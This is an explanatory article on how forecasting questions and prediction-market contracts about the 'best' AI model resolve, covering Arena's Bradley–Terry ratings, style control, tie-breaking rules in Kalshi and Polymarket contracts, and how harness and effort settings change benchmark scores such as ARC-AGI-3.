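# Defining the "best" AI model in forecasting questions: benchmarks, rankings and resolution criteria

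## What a forecasting question needs and why "best" does not supply it

A forecasting question concerns a future event and has a deadline and written rules for deciding the answer. Forecasters answer with probabilities. On platforms such as Metaculus, they earn points for accuracy. On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, they trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if the event happens. A one-dollar contract trading at 41 cents therefore implies a chance of roughly 41%.

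AI is a regular subject on these sites. Typical questions are which company will have the best AI model at the end of the month, or in what year an AI system will first reach some level of ability. When the deadline comes, somebody has to declare the outcome, a step forecasters call resolution. They need a basis for that decision, such as a public ranking, a test score, an index that combines many tests, or perhaps a panel of judges. People disagree about which of these to use, and much of the disagreement comes from the word "best".

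### The parts of a question

The question "Will Google have the best AI model at the end of October 2026?" has an event and a deadline, but it lacks resolution criteria, the written conditions that determine how a question resolves. It also lacks a resolution source, the page, body or person whose statement decides the outcome. Finally, it has no fallback, which is an instruction for what to do if the source disappears, changes or gives no clear answer. Without a fallback, the platform may have to annul the question, which means closing it without a winner.

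Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, in a copy from November 2024, advise question writers to define their terms even at the risk of pedantry, prefer numbers that a reliable publisher releases regularly, and write down how the question resolves in plausible edge cases. The guidelines distinguish the closing date, after which nobody can change a forecast, from the resolution date, when the organisers expect to know the answer. The resolution date on the form is often a guess and is not binding, so the text of the question has to state the date that counts. Metaculus also rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they are important enough to justify the work. Such a limit favours public rankings, because reading the first row of a table is much faster than carefully comparing two AI models.

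Fallbacks matter a good deal when the source is an AI ranking, because publishers keep rebuilding their rankings. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, announced version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October, four days before the deadline in the example. The new version dropped three tests, added two and upgraded three. The gap between the leader and the best open-weights model (one whose developer lets anyone download it) was 3 points in the old version and 12 in the new. A question that named only "the Intelligence Index" would have left forecasters guessing which version counted.

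### The clairvoyance test

Metaculus recommends a check that it credits to Phil Tetlock, a psychologist known for his forecasting tournaments. A question passes if a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future could answer it without asking what the author meant.

One question that struggles to pass, according to the guidelines, is whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply. Even after watching every computation the system ever performs, the clairvoyant would still have to ask what a goal is and how to tell one from another. The recommended fix is to replace the broad question with several narrow ones that a clairvoyant could answer.

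"Best AI model" also fails the test, as rankings from autumn 2026 illustrate. Arena is a public ranking based on users' blind votes between two models' answers. IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology news site, reported Arena's standings for the week of 12 to 18 October. The Intelligence Index is a composite index, which combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one number. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The research institute Epoch AI publishes another composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). After OpenAI launched Astra in September, Lee listed the ECI's leaders in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

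| Ranking | Standings from | First | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text (IT之家) | 12–18 October | Gemini 4 Argon (Google), 1525 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), 1507 |
| Intelligence Index v5 (Artificial Analysis) | 27 October | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), 58 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), 57 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (Lee) | after Astra's launch in September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), 166 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic), 164 |

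Three different companies led the three rankings, and a model that led one could place much lower on another. Gemini 4 Argon, first on Arena, came sixth on the Intelligence Index, eight points behind the leader. GPT-6 Astra, first on the ECI, did not make the top ten of Arena's text ranking. A bet on Google would have won under the first row of the table and lost under the other two.

The Epoch figures are the oldest of the three and do not show who led that index at the end of October. They also vary a little, and another Epoch page from September, titled *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the model at 167. Epoch AI explains that scores can shift slightly even for models with no new results, because it fits all its data jointly. It also requires at least four benchmark results before it scores a model, so a new release can be missing from the index for reasons unrelated to its quality.

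Developers also make their own claims about which model is best. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, introduced "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Even knowing this claim and every number in the table, the clairvoyant would still have to ask which of them the question writer meant by "best".

### What "best" leaves open

Most obviously, "best" does not specify a task, and different models lead at different tasks. Lee splits the ECI by field and finds Astra at a record 170 in mathematics but at 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 reaches 167. The gap between two earlier models also varied by field in July, when Opus 5 trailed Fable 5 by 159 to 161 on the general index but tied with it in software engineering, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Artificial Analysis reports that Opus 5.5 leads three of the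 nine tests in the Intelligence Index, Astra two, and four other models one each. Arena runs separate boards for different uses, and these also have different leaders. In the week when Argon led the text board, IT之家 reported that Opus 5.5 led the boards for front-end web development, where Argon was ninth, and for agents (models that carry out a task over many steps with tools), where Argon was seventh.

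Which model is best also depends on the user and the task, so the answer can differ between people, or for one person from one task to the next. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the newsletter writer thezvi judged it not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but clearly the better choice for long or difficult tasks.

"Best" can also take price into account. At their strongest settings, Opus 5.5 costs $10.04 per task in the Intelligence Index, Astra costs $6.24, and GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, costs $1.27. Sol scores 55 against Opus 5.5's 58, so someone paying for thousands of tasks might well call Sol the best of the three.

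Comparing models at their strongest setting is itself a choice, because current models have an effort setting that controls how much computation they spend on an answer. Opus 5.5, which leads the Artificial Analysis index, scored 58 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, for about a tenth of the cost. Its low-effort score is one point below that of Claude Haiku 5.5 at maximum effort. If a question specifies only the model and not the setting, the score it refers to could vary by 23 points.

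The software around a model during a test, its harness, can matter as much. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with a harness that included OpenAI's own components, and 62.7% with a neutral one.

A question writer also has to decide whether a model must be available to the public. The Intelligence Index lists Kimi K3.1 Pro as the top open-weights model, at 46, with a note that its developer has not yet released the weights. Among models that people could download, the top score was 32. Live Science reports that OpenAI abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. The criteria for a question about "OpenAI's best model" therefore need to specify whether unreleased models count.

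Last, the answer changes over time. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Neither model had appeared among October's leaders. A question therefore needs to specify a date, and preferably an hour and a time zone.

### Six ways for a question to fail

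A question writer can close most of these gaps by naming one ranking, one leaderboard and one date, but the question may still be poor. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide from a 2019 forecasting project by Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber, lists six ways technical questions miss the uncertainty their writers wanted to capture.

*Ambiguity* comes from terms with several meanings. The guide's example is "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which usually means something like human-level ability at all kinds of tasks. The term has become no clearer since. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day say AGI was created around the time of this model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the model on ARC-AGI-3, had the same results but said that a near-perfect score on that benchmark does not prove AGI.

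A question is *underspecified* when its criteria don't cover an outcome that could well occur. Suppose a question resolves Yes if a journal article finds that speech recognition software makes fewer errors than people do. If the article finds this for business meetings but not for most other kinds of speech, the criteria don't settle how the question resolves. In questions about rankings, the usual gap is how to treat ties. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at the top of its index. In October, Argon led Fable 5 by 11 points on Arena's code board, with a margin of error of 17 points on Argon's score. IT之家 treats gaps of that kind as ties, but a bettor who held a contract on "first place" might not.

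A *spurious resolution* satisfies the wording of the criteria but not the intended meaning of the question. The guide gives the example of a question about whether a government will nationalise an AI lab. It would resolve Yes if the United States took over Ford to rescue car manufacturing, because Ford happens to own a self-driving research division.

*Trivial pathways* are harder to spot, because the question itself can be clear. Forecasters once had to estimate how efficiently the best AI player of the video game Dota 2 would learn in 2020. The sensible method was to guess whether OpenAI would build another player, which has little to do with how hard the game is. Monthly questions about the best model are very prone to this problem. Much depends on whether a company launches a model on the 28th or on the 3rd of the next month, and a decision like OpenAI's on GPT-6.1 Astra can decide the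 answer without any change in the technology.

A question suffers from *failed parameter tuning* when its threshold makes the answer nearly certain or makes it depend on an unimportant detail. Asking when AI could do 100% of jobs is very different from asking about 99.999%, since a few odd occupations may be hard to automate for uninteresting reasons. In late October, the leading model already scored 58 on the Intelligence Index, so asking whether any model would reach 50 by the end of the year would have been pointless.

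The sixth failure is bad *incentives*, where the forecast that earns the most differs from what the forecaster believes. The guide's example is the end of the world, and a question on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2030 has the same problem. If the answer is Yes, nobody will be alive to collect, so the most profitable forecast is the lowest probability the platform accepts.

### How well a measured event stands in for the one that matters

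In several of these failures, the event that matters, E, can happen without the event that the criteria measure, Y, or Y can happen without E. Allan Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance, wrote in *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) that for an indicator to be accurate, P(Y|E) and P(not Y|not E) should both be close to 1. This means that Y should almost always happen if E does, and almost never happen if E does not.

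Invented numbers show what a shortfall costs. Let E be "Google has the most capable model that the public can use" and Y be "a Google model is first on the named ranking". Suppose that P(E) = 0.3, that the ranking puts Google first in 90% of the cases where E is true, and that it also does so in 20% of the cases where E is false. Then

P(Y) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

P(E|Y) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66

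A well-informed market would price this contract at 41 cents. A newspaper reader who took that price as the chance that Google has the most capable model would overestimate the chance by 11 points. If the contract resolves Yes, E still has about a one in three chance of being false. A No is more informative here, because P(E|not Y) is 0.03 / 0.59, or about 5%.

In this case, the low false-alarm rate in Dafoe's condition matters more than the high P(Y|E). Raising P(Y|E) from 0.9 to 1 increases P(E|Y) only from 0.66 to 0.68, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.2 to 0.05 increases it to 0.89. The rarer the event, the larger the share of Yes results that are false alarms. With P(E) at 0.05 and the original error rates, the probability of E given a Yes is only 19%, which is a serious problem for questions about dramatic and unlikely advances.

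Real measurements err in both directions. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can receive a low ECI score despite great ability in its own field, which lowers P(Y|E) if that field matters for the question. It also warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, so that the index overestimates some models, which raises P(Y|not E). Estimating either probability requires some idea of what E is, so an author who has never decided what "best" means cannot tell a good indicator from a bad one.

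The error rates can also change. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In the example, developers who work on their place in the ranking instead of on the model increase the rate of false alarms. If that rate rises from 0.2 to 0.4, P(Y) rises to 0.55 and P(E|Y) falls to 0.49, so a Yes is slightly more likely to be wrong about E than right.

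## Settling the question by a live public ranking

Polymarket and Kalshi mostly use Arena's rankings to decide which AI model is "best". In August 2025, Polymarket ran a market on which company would have the best AI model at the end of the month. Under its rules, the winner would be the company with the highest score in a specified table on Arena's website at noon Eastern Time on 31 August. The market had $7.5 million in trading volume, according to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, which reproduces the rules.

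### The case for a public table

A platform can open a new market every month at almost no cost because the top row of a table is quick to read. Traders also get their money quickly. Kalshi normally settles no later than the day after a contract expires. Robinhood's page for *Which AI company will have the best coding model*, a contract on another public ranking, lists the payout time as "usually within 1 hour".

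The platform doesn't have to judge anything either. If Polymarket's staff decided which model was best, they would be deciding which of their customers to pay, and the losers would have good reason to suspect them. With a public table, everyone can check the result on the same page. Outsiders can also check much of the calculation, because the company behind Arena, then called LMArena, published its ranking code, and it releases part of its data. But Arena has interests of its own, because it earns money by evaluating models for businesses and AI developers, according to its *FAQ*.

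A contract that names the table also adopts Arena's rules about which models count. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) limits the ranking to models that the public can use, except when a developer offers its model on Arena early and publicly commits to a general release within two weeks. The question writer therefore doesn't need a separate rule for unreleased models.

Perhaps the best argument for a live ranking is that it keeps updating. On a fixed test, models eventually come close to 100%. An Arena score has no ceiling because it measures wins against other models, and users bring new prompts every day. New models also join quickly. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists five additions to the text ranking on 25 September and Gemini 4 Argon five days later. By 22 November, the text ranking covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026). Someone can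 therefore write a contract in January for the following December without knowing which models will compete.

This ranking is convenient to use, but it narrows the question. Arena introduces the text ranking with the words "Which model is the best at everyday chat?", so the title "best AI model" is too broad for a market that resolves on it.

### From votes to scores

In an Arena battle, the user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Arena then shows which models wrote the answers, and it counts only votes cast before that.

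Arena also filters the votes. In July 2025, it tightened its limits on very common prompts, which remove around 10% of all votes. It also tightened its filter for conversations in which users try to identify the model, which removes less than 4%. Two months later, it began dropping votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

To turn the remaining votes into scores, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives each model i a rating Ri and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their ratings:

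P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400))

If the ratings are equal, the chance is 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%, or odds of ten to one.

The computer then finds the set of ratings for all models that best fits the recorded votes. If there are only two models and i wins 530 of 1,000 votes, the rating gap is 400 × log10(530/470), or about 21 points. With hundreds of models, a win over a strong model raises a rating more than a win over a weak one, and two models that have never met can be compared through opponents they share.

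Adding 200 points to every rating would leave all the predicted win rates unchanged, so a rating such as 1525 is meaningful only relative to other ratings. The answer to a question such as "Will any model reach 1600 on Arena?" therefore depends partly on where Arena anchors the scale, which makes the question riskier than it looks.

Many people still call these scores Elo ratings, after the chess system that Arena used until December 2023. Elo adjusts the ratings after every game, and Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) notes that someone has to choose how much each win or loss changes them. Bradley–Terry needs no such setting and ignores the order of the votes.

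The ranking reduces each model to a single overall score. If one model is better at programming and another at poetry, their order depends on how often users ask for each, so it can change with the mix of prompts even if the models stay the same. In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats that it turns into battles between two models. These chats contain more programming and more long, difficult prompts. Arena warned that scores might shift slightly as it added these votes, and it corrected for two biases in them: voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies in the chat.

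### Confidence intervals and ranks

Arena estimates each score from a limited number of votes, so it publishes a 95% confidence interval with the score. In the standings for 5 to 11 October that IT之家 (ITHome, 2026) published on 12 October, Gemini 4 Argon had 1525 ± 9 from 4,892 votes, while the much older Claude Opus 4.6, at its high setting, had 1504 ± 3 from 79,415. Arena normally lists a model once its rating has stabilised, after at least 1,000 votes, so new models tend to have wide intervals at first.

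For a long time, Arena computed ranks from these intervals. It treated model A as statistically better than model B if the lower end of A's interval was above the upper end of B's. A model's rank was one plus the number of models statistically better than it, so several models could share a rank. A wide interval helped a new model's rank, because few rivals had intervals entirely above its high upper end.

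Arena no longer ranks models this way. LMArena's announcement of the change is undated, but the models in its example suggest late 2025. The Rank column now orders models by score and gives each its own place. Ties appear only in a second column, the rank spread, which shows the best and worst ranks that the intervals allow. The best rank is the same as the old rank. The worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals have an upper bound above the model's lower bound. ITHome's table fits the new rule, with two models at 1504 in third and fourth place.

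The distinction affects payouts because some contracts still use the old rank. A technical change in the intervals can affect these contracts even when no model has become better or worse. In July 2025, Arena began to give more weight to battles between models that appear less often, and warned that the wider intervals would produce more ties. This made it harder to win a contract that paid only for a sole leader.

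### Style control

In August 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, shared sixth place in the ranking with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many users considered far better. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the ranking, examined whether long, heavily formatted answers were winning votes for reasons other than their content.

The method adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry regression, for the length of the two answers and for their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature it takes the difference between the answers and divides it by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (word fragments) then count as almost equal, at 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. In simplified form, the regression becomes

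log-odds that i beats j = (strength of i − strength of j) + (style difference × style weight)

and the computer estimates the strengths and the style weights together. The resulting score describes how a model would do against answers of the same length and formatting.

With all four controls, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th, Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th, and the leader stayed first. Length had the largest weight, 0.249, about eight times that of lists, which came second.

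LMSYS acknowledged that this analysis is only observational. A long answer may win because it explains its reasoning step by step, in which case adjusting for length removes credit for some real quality as well as for padding. The choice of features is also open to debate. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

Arena therefore has two text tables, and a contract has to specify which one counts. The table without style control shows whose answers people preferred, while the style-controlled table estimates whose answers they would prefer if the style were equal. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* labels the style-controlled table as the default view in its October 2026 data.

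### What the contracts pay for

Kalshi has written at least two contracts on Arena's ranking, and they treat ties in opposite ways. The first, *TOPAI*, pays if a company has the top-ranked model at 10:00 AM Eastern Time on any day before the end date. A tie for the top rank does not meet this condition. Two companies can both win by leading on different days, so the prices for all companies can reasonably add up to more than a dollar.

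TOPAI's tie clause refers to "another LLM" (large language model) without requiring that it come from another company. On 22 November, Google had the three highest models on Arena's table, with Gemini 4 Carbon at 1527 and Argon at 1520. If those two models' intervals overlapped, a literal reading of the clause would deny Google the payout because its best model was tied with its second best.

The other contract, Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*, is about individual models at 10:00 AM on a single date. If models share the top rank, the highest score decides the winner, then the most votes, then the earlier release date. Both contracts refer to the old "UB" (upper bound) ranks.

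TOPMODEL's first two steps always select the model with the highest score, whatever the intervals are. That model always has an old rank of 1, because no other model's interval can lie wholly above its own, and it then wins the tie-break by score. The later steps matter only if models tie for the highest score, and they favour older models. In the October table, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 both scored 1504. If that had been the highest score, Opus 4.6 would have won because it had 79,415 votes to Fable 5's 40,026.

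Polymarket's August 2025 market used the score directly, with style control off, and broke ties by the alphabetical order of company names, so Google would have beaten xAI in a tie. The rules did not specify whether two models were tied if their scores showed the same whole number on the page but had different decimals. This could easily have mattered, since three of the nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten have the same printed score in the October 2026 table. On 22 November, Google in third place and Meta in fourth both had 1512.

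The 2026 rules close this gap. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* decides the winner by rank, then by score, including unrounded values, and then by alphabetical order. Arena now gives every model its own rank, so rank alone should settle nearly every case. Polymarket checks the ranking at noon, two hours after Kalshi, so an update in between could give the two platforms different winners.

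The titles of these markets do not show which table is used to resolve them. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* reproduces a Polymarket market for 31 December 2025 that used the table with style control on and resolved to Google. Accrue's *Which company has second best AI model end of December?* covers a market for the same day that used the table with style control off. The same company could therefore have been both "top" and "second best".

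Polymarket Explorer's *Will Z.ai have a #1 AI model by December 31, 2026?* describes another Polymarket market, in which a tie for first place is enough for a Yes, the reverse of the rule in Kalshi's TOPAI. This clause could have led to a Yes for several companies at once under the old ranks, but it has almost no effect under the new ones because the Rank column contains no ties.

### Models without enough votes

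Arena made a larger change on 30 July 2026, when it introduced AutoEval scores for models that do not yet have enough human votes. Arena trains a reward model, a program that predicts which answer people will prefer, on millions of earlier votes. A new model answers prompts from recent battles, and the reward model's predictions replace users' votes. This produces a score in under an hour.

Polymarket does not accept these scores. Orrery's *Will claude-opus-5-max be the best AI model on August 31, 2026?* reproduces the rules for a market on individual models, under which models marked "AutoEval" at the time of the check "will not be considered", even if they display a rank or score. The market could therefore resolve to the second model in the table if the model ranked first at noon is new and still marked "AutoEval".

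The exclusion makes sense for close races. In Arena's own test, AutoEval picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when the true gap was above 10 points, and every time when it was above 15. On 22 November, the top two models were 7 points apart. But the exclusion also means that the date on which human votes replace the automatic ones can decide a market, even though traders meant to bet on the quality of the models.

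Under the August rules, Polymarket adds no models after the market opens, and any unlisted winner counts as "Other". A trader who expects a surprise launch can buy "Other", but the bet can win only if the new model collects its human votes in time.

The August market also resolves to "Other" if Arena's page disappears for good, while a temporary outage only delays resolution. Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20* (2026) shows that two months earlier, the platform would have used "another resolution source", which it did not name. The newer rule is more predictable because nobody has to choose a replacement after the bets are in. But it would pay the holders of "Other" because a website had closed, which is a spurious resolution if the leading model was on the list.

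### When every listed company can lose

Some live tables rank models by benchmark scores rather than votes. LiveBench is a benchmark whose operators regularly rewrite the questions so that models can't simply memorise the answers. Kalshi's *CODINGMODEL* uses LiveBench's "Coding Average" column as it stands at 10:00 AM Eastern Time on a given date.

If several companies tie for first place, their Yes contracts split the dollar equally, rounded down to a whole cent. In a two-way tie, each Yes pays 50 cents. In a three-way tie, a Yes pays 33 cents and a No pays 67. Polymarket Explorer's *Will xAI have the best AI model for coding* describes a market on the same column for the end of 2025 that broke ties alphabetically. Under that rule, if Anthropic and OpenAI had tied, a Yes on Anthropic would have paid a full dollar and a Yes on OpenAI nothing.

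Kalshi's contract for 31 December 2026 covers nine companies. A Yes on any of them becomes worthless if a company outside the list comes first, according to Sun Media's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Chinese-language news report. This was a real possibility in August, when Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99 and Smaug-Agentic was fifth with 82.47. Abacus.AI, which had no contract on Kalshi, had made Smaug-Agentic by further training Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

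Sun Media also reports the forecasts of an eight-member panel, which put the chance of an unlisted winner at 9.5%. If that is right, the nine Yes prices should add up to about 90 cents. Rescaling them to 100%, as people often do when they turn market prices into a forecast, would overstate each listed company's chance of winning. Polymarket's "Other" option avoids this by putting a price on the chance of an unlisted winner.

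The panel and the traders also disagreed about the favourites to lead the table four months later, even though the rule for reading it was precise. Anthropic's contract cost nearly 60 cents, while the panel's median forecasts were 35.0% for Anthropic and 36.7% for OpenAI.

### The table of 12 October 2026

Arena's October standings show how much can depend on the rule for ties. The scores in the following table come from ITHome, and the last column applies the old ranking rule to them.

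| Place | Model | Score | Interval | Old rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Argon, high | 1525 ± 9 | 1516–1534 | 1 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5.5, high | 1507 ± 8 | 1499–1515 | 2 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 4.6, high | 1504 ± 3 | 1501–1507 | 2 |
| 4 | Claude Fable 5, high | 1504 ± 4 | 1500–1508 | 2 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 4.7, high | 1501 ± 4 | 1497–1505 | 2 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5.1, max | 1501 ± 6 | 1495–1507 | 2 |
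| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1498 ± 3 | 1495–1501 | 2 |
| 8 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 1497 ± 5 | 1492–1502 | 2 |
| 9 | Muse Spark 1.3, max | 1494 ± 6 | 1488–1500 | 3 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1494 ± 4 | 1490–1498 | 5 |

Argon leads Opus 5.5 by 18 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−18/400)) = 0.526, so Argon would win about 53% of their battles. It would win only about 54% against the model in tenth place. A contract that pays out on only one company would therefore be decided by small differences.

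Under the old rule, Argon alone holds rank 1 because the lower end of its interval, 1516, is one point above the upper end of Opus 5.5's, 1515. Seven of the other models in the top ten share rank 2. If either Argon's or Opus 5.5's interval were one point wider on each side, the two intervals would meet and Opus 5.5 would join Argon at rank 1.

The next table shows who would be paid in each case, using the old ranks for contracts that depend on rank. ITHome's figures are close to those in Arena's default view, so they probably include style control. For the comparison, the table without style control is assumed to have the same numbers.

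| Contract | Intervals as printed | One interval a point wider |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, TOPAI | Google | Nobody that day |
| Kalshi, TOPMODEL | Argon | Argon |
| Polymarket, "best" (2025 rules) | Google | Google |
| Polymarket, "best" (2026 rules) | Google | Google |
| Polymarket, "#1 AI model" | Google | Google and Anthropic |

If Kalshi's rule for the LiveBench contract applied here, contracts on Google and Anthropic would each pay 50 cents. If the new Rank column replaced the old ranks, Google or its model would win in every row in both cases.

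The evidence about the two models barely changes between the columns. If their errors are independent, a gap above √(9² + 8²), or about 12 points, is significant at the 95% level, and the actual gap is 18. For someone with no prior view, that gap implies a probability of about 99.8% that Argon has the higher true rating. Widening Argon's interval by a point lowers this to 99.7%. Requiring the two intervals not to overlap is a much stricter test, and under it this small drop in probability changes the payout.

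The printed table can't show for certain which column applies, because all four numbers in the comparison are rounded and each could be off by up to half a point. The true distance between the ends of the intervals could therefore be anything from −1 to 3 points. Settling a contract like TOPAI requires the unrounded values, which its terms do not mention.

Ties under the old rule are also far more common when a board has few votes. On Arena's code board that week, Argon led with 1562 ± 17 from only 1,233 votes, so any model whose interval reached 1545 would have shared first place. At least eleven models from five companies did. TOPAI's tie clause would have paid nobody, while a clause that accepts ties would have paid bets on Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot and Xiaomi.

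## Settling it by a score on a fixed test

A live ranking has a leader every month, even if no model has improved. People who care more about AI progress than about which company is ahead tend to ask a threshold question, in the form "Will any model score at least X on benchmark B by date D?"

If X is above the current record, a Yes means an AI system has done something new. It doesn't matter which company reaches X first, and a rival's launch the next day can't change the answer. The record can only go up, so a platform can pay out early. Kalshi has a contract on whether a language model will reach 60% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. The contract closes as soon as one does, according to the copy of its terms at Octagon AI.

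The threshold also means the same thing over time. A score of 60% on 500 problems is 300 correct answers whenever the test is run, whereas an Arena score depends on the other models. Forecasters can therefore compare this year's models with last year's and extend the trend.

Someone who doubts a result can also rerun the test if they have the tasks, the testing software and access to the model. The tasks are often the obstacle. If the benchmark's owner keeps them private, nobody else can repeat the official test, but publishing them lets developers train on the answers.

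These are good reasons to prefer a fixed test to a ranking for questions about progress. But they apply only if the test is fixed, and naming a benchmark specifies much less about the test than it seems to.

### One model, two scores

The puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions they need compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists twelve scores for Astra, from two harnesses and six effort settings. The last column of the table below gives the whole-number thresholds that Astra would reach with the Provider Adapter but miss with the Standard harness.

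| Effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Thresholds with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 63–98% |
| xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 60–98% |
| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 55–99% |
| medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 39–98% |
| low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 18–98% |
| none | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 36–96% |
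| best of any | 62.7% | 99.9% | 63–99% |

If any effort setting counts, the question resolves Yes with both harnesses at a threshold of 50% and No with both at 100%. At every whole-number threshold from 63% to 99%, the resolution depends on which harness is used.

The effort setting can also change how a question resolves, because more effort doesn't always produce a higher score. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 99.9% at "high" but 98.6% at maximum effort. A question with a 99% threshold would therefore resolve Yes if any setting counts and No if the criteria specify maximum effort. OpenAI announced 99.9%, but the draft it sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

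The harnesses differ mainly in what information the model retains. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

OpenAI had complained about the neutral harness before Astra's launch, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). After each action, the harness discarded the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, so Sol had to work out the game afresh on every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while producing about a sixth as much output. OpenAI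 argues that tests should use the new settings because its products do.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because a shared interface allows a fair comparison between companies. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

The choice of harness depends on what the question is for. If it concerns what AI will be able to do by some date, OpenAI has the better argument, since developers can use the features in its adapter. If it concerns the speed of progress, the Standard harness is the better choice because the earlier scores come from it. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%.

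ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both harnesses, so criteria that name the leaderboard also have to name one harness or state that either counts.

They also have to cover harnesses that other people build. This problem came up in April 2026 in *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* on Manifold, a site where users write their own markets. The market's creator had seen a fairly simple harness take Claude Opus 4.6 to about 80% on the public games, and feared that accepting such results would turn the market into a race to submit a harness for verification. One trader replied that nobody could objectively define "scaffolding", another word for such software. Whether a harness counts can make a large difference. The Next Web reports that Nvidia built one that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

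### The other conditions of the test

Many benchmarks have several parts, or splits, and a model can score quite differently on each. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 but 7.8% on the leaderboard, which uses games that outsiders can't see. A question asking whether Sol scores at least 10% would resolve yes on the public games and no on the leaderboard.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, has four difficulty tiers. Polymarket's rules in Struct's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027?* require 90% "on the FrontierMath Exam" without specifying a tier, so Astra's 97.6% on Tier 4 could count. It would not count under the rules in Struct's *Will any OpenAI GPT model score at least 70% on the FrontierMath Exam?*, which specify Tiers 1 to 3. It also would not count under Manifold's *Will any AI model score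 >80% on Epoch's Frontier Math Benchmark in 2025?*, which required a result on the full benchmark.

The scoring can change even if the tasks stay the same. ARC Prize originally compared each ARC-AGI-3 result with the second-best human player on that level. In 2026, it switched to the median player and raised the maximum score per level from 100% to 115%. The creator of Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* would have preferred to keep the old rules, which people had already traded on. But ARC Prize doesn't publish results for the private games, so nobody else could calculate scores under the old rules, and the creator accepted the new ones.

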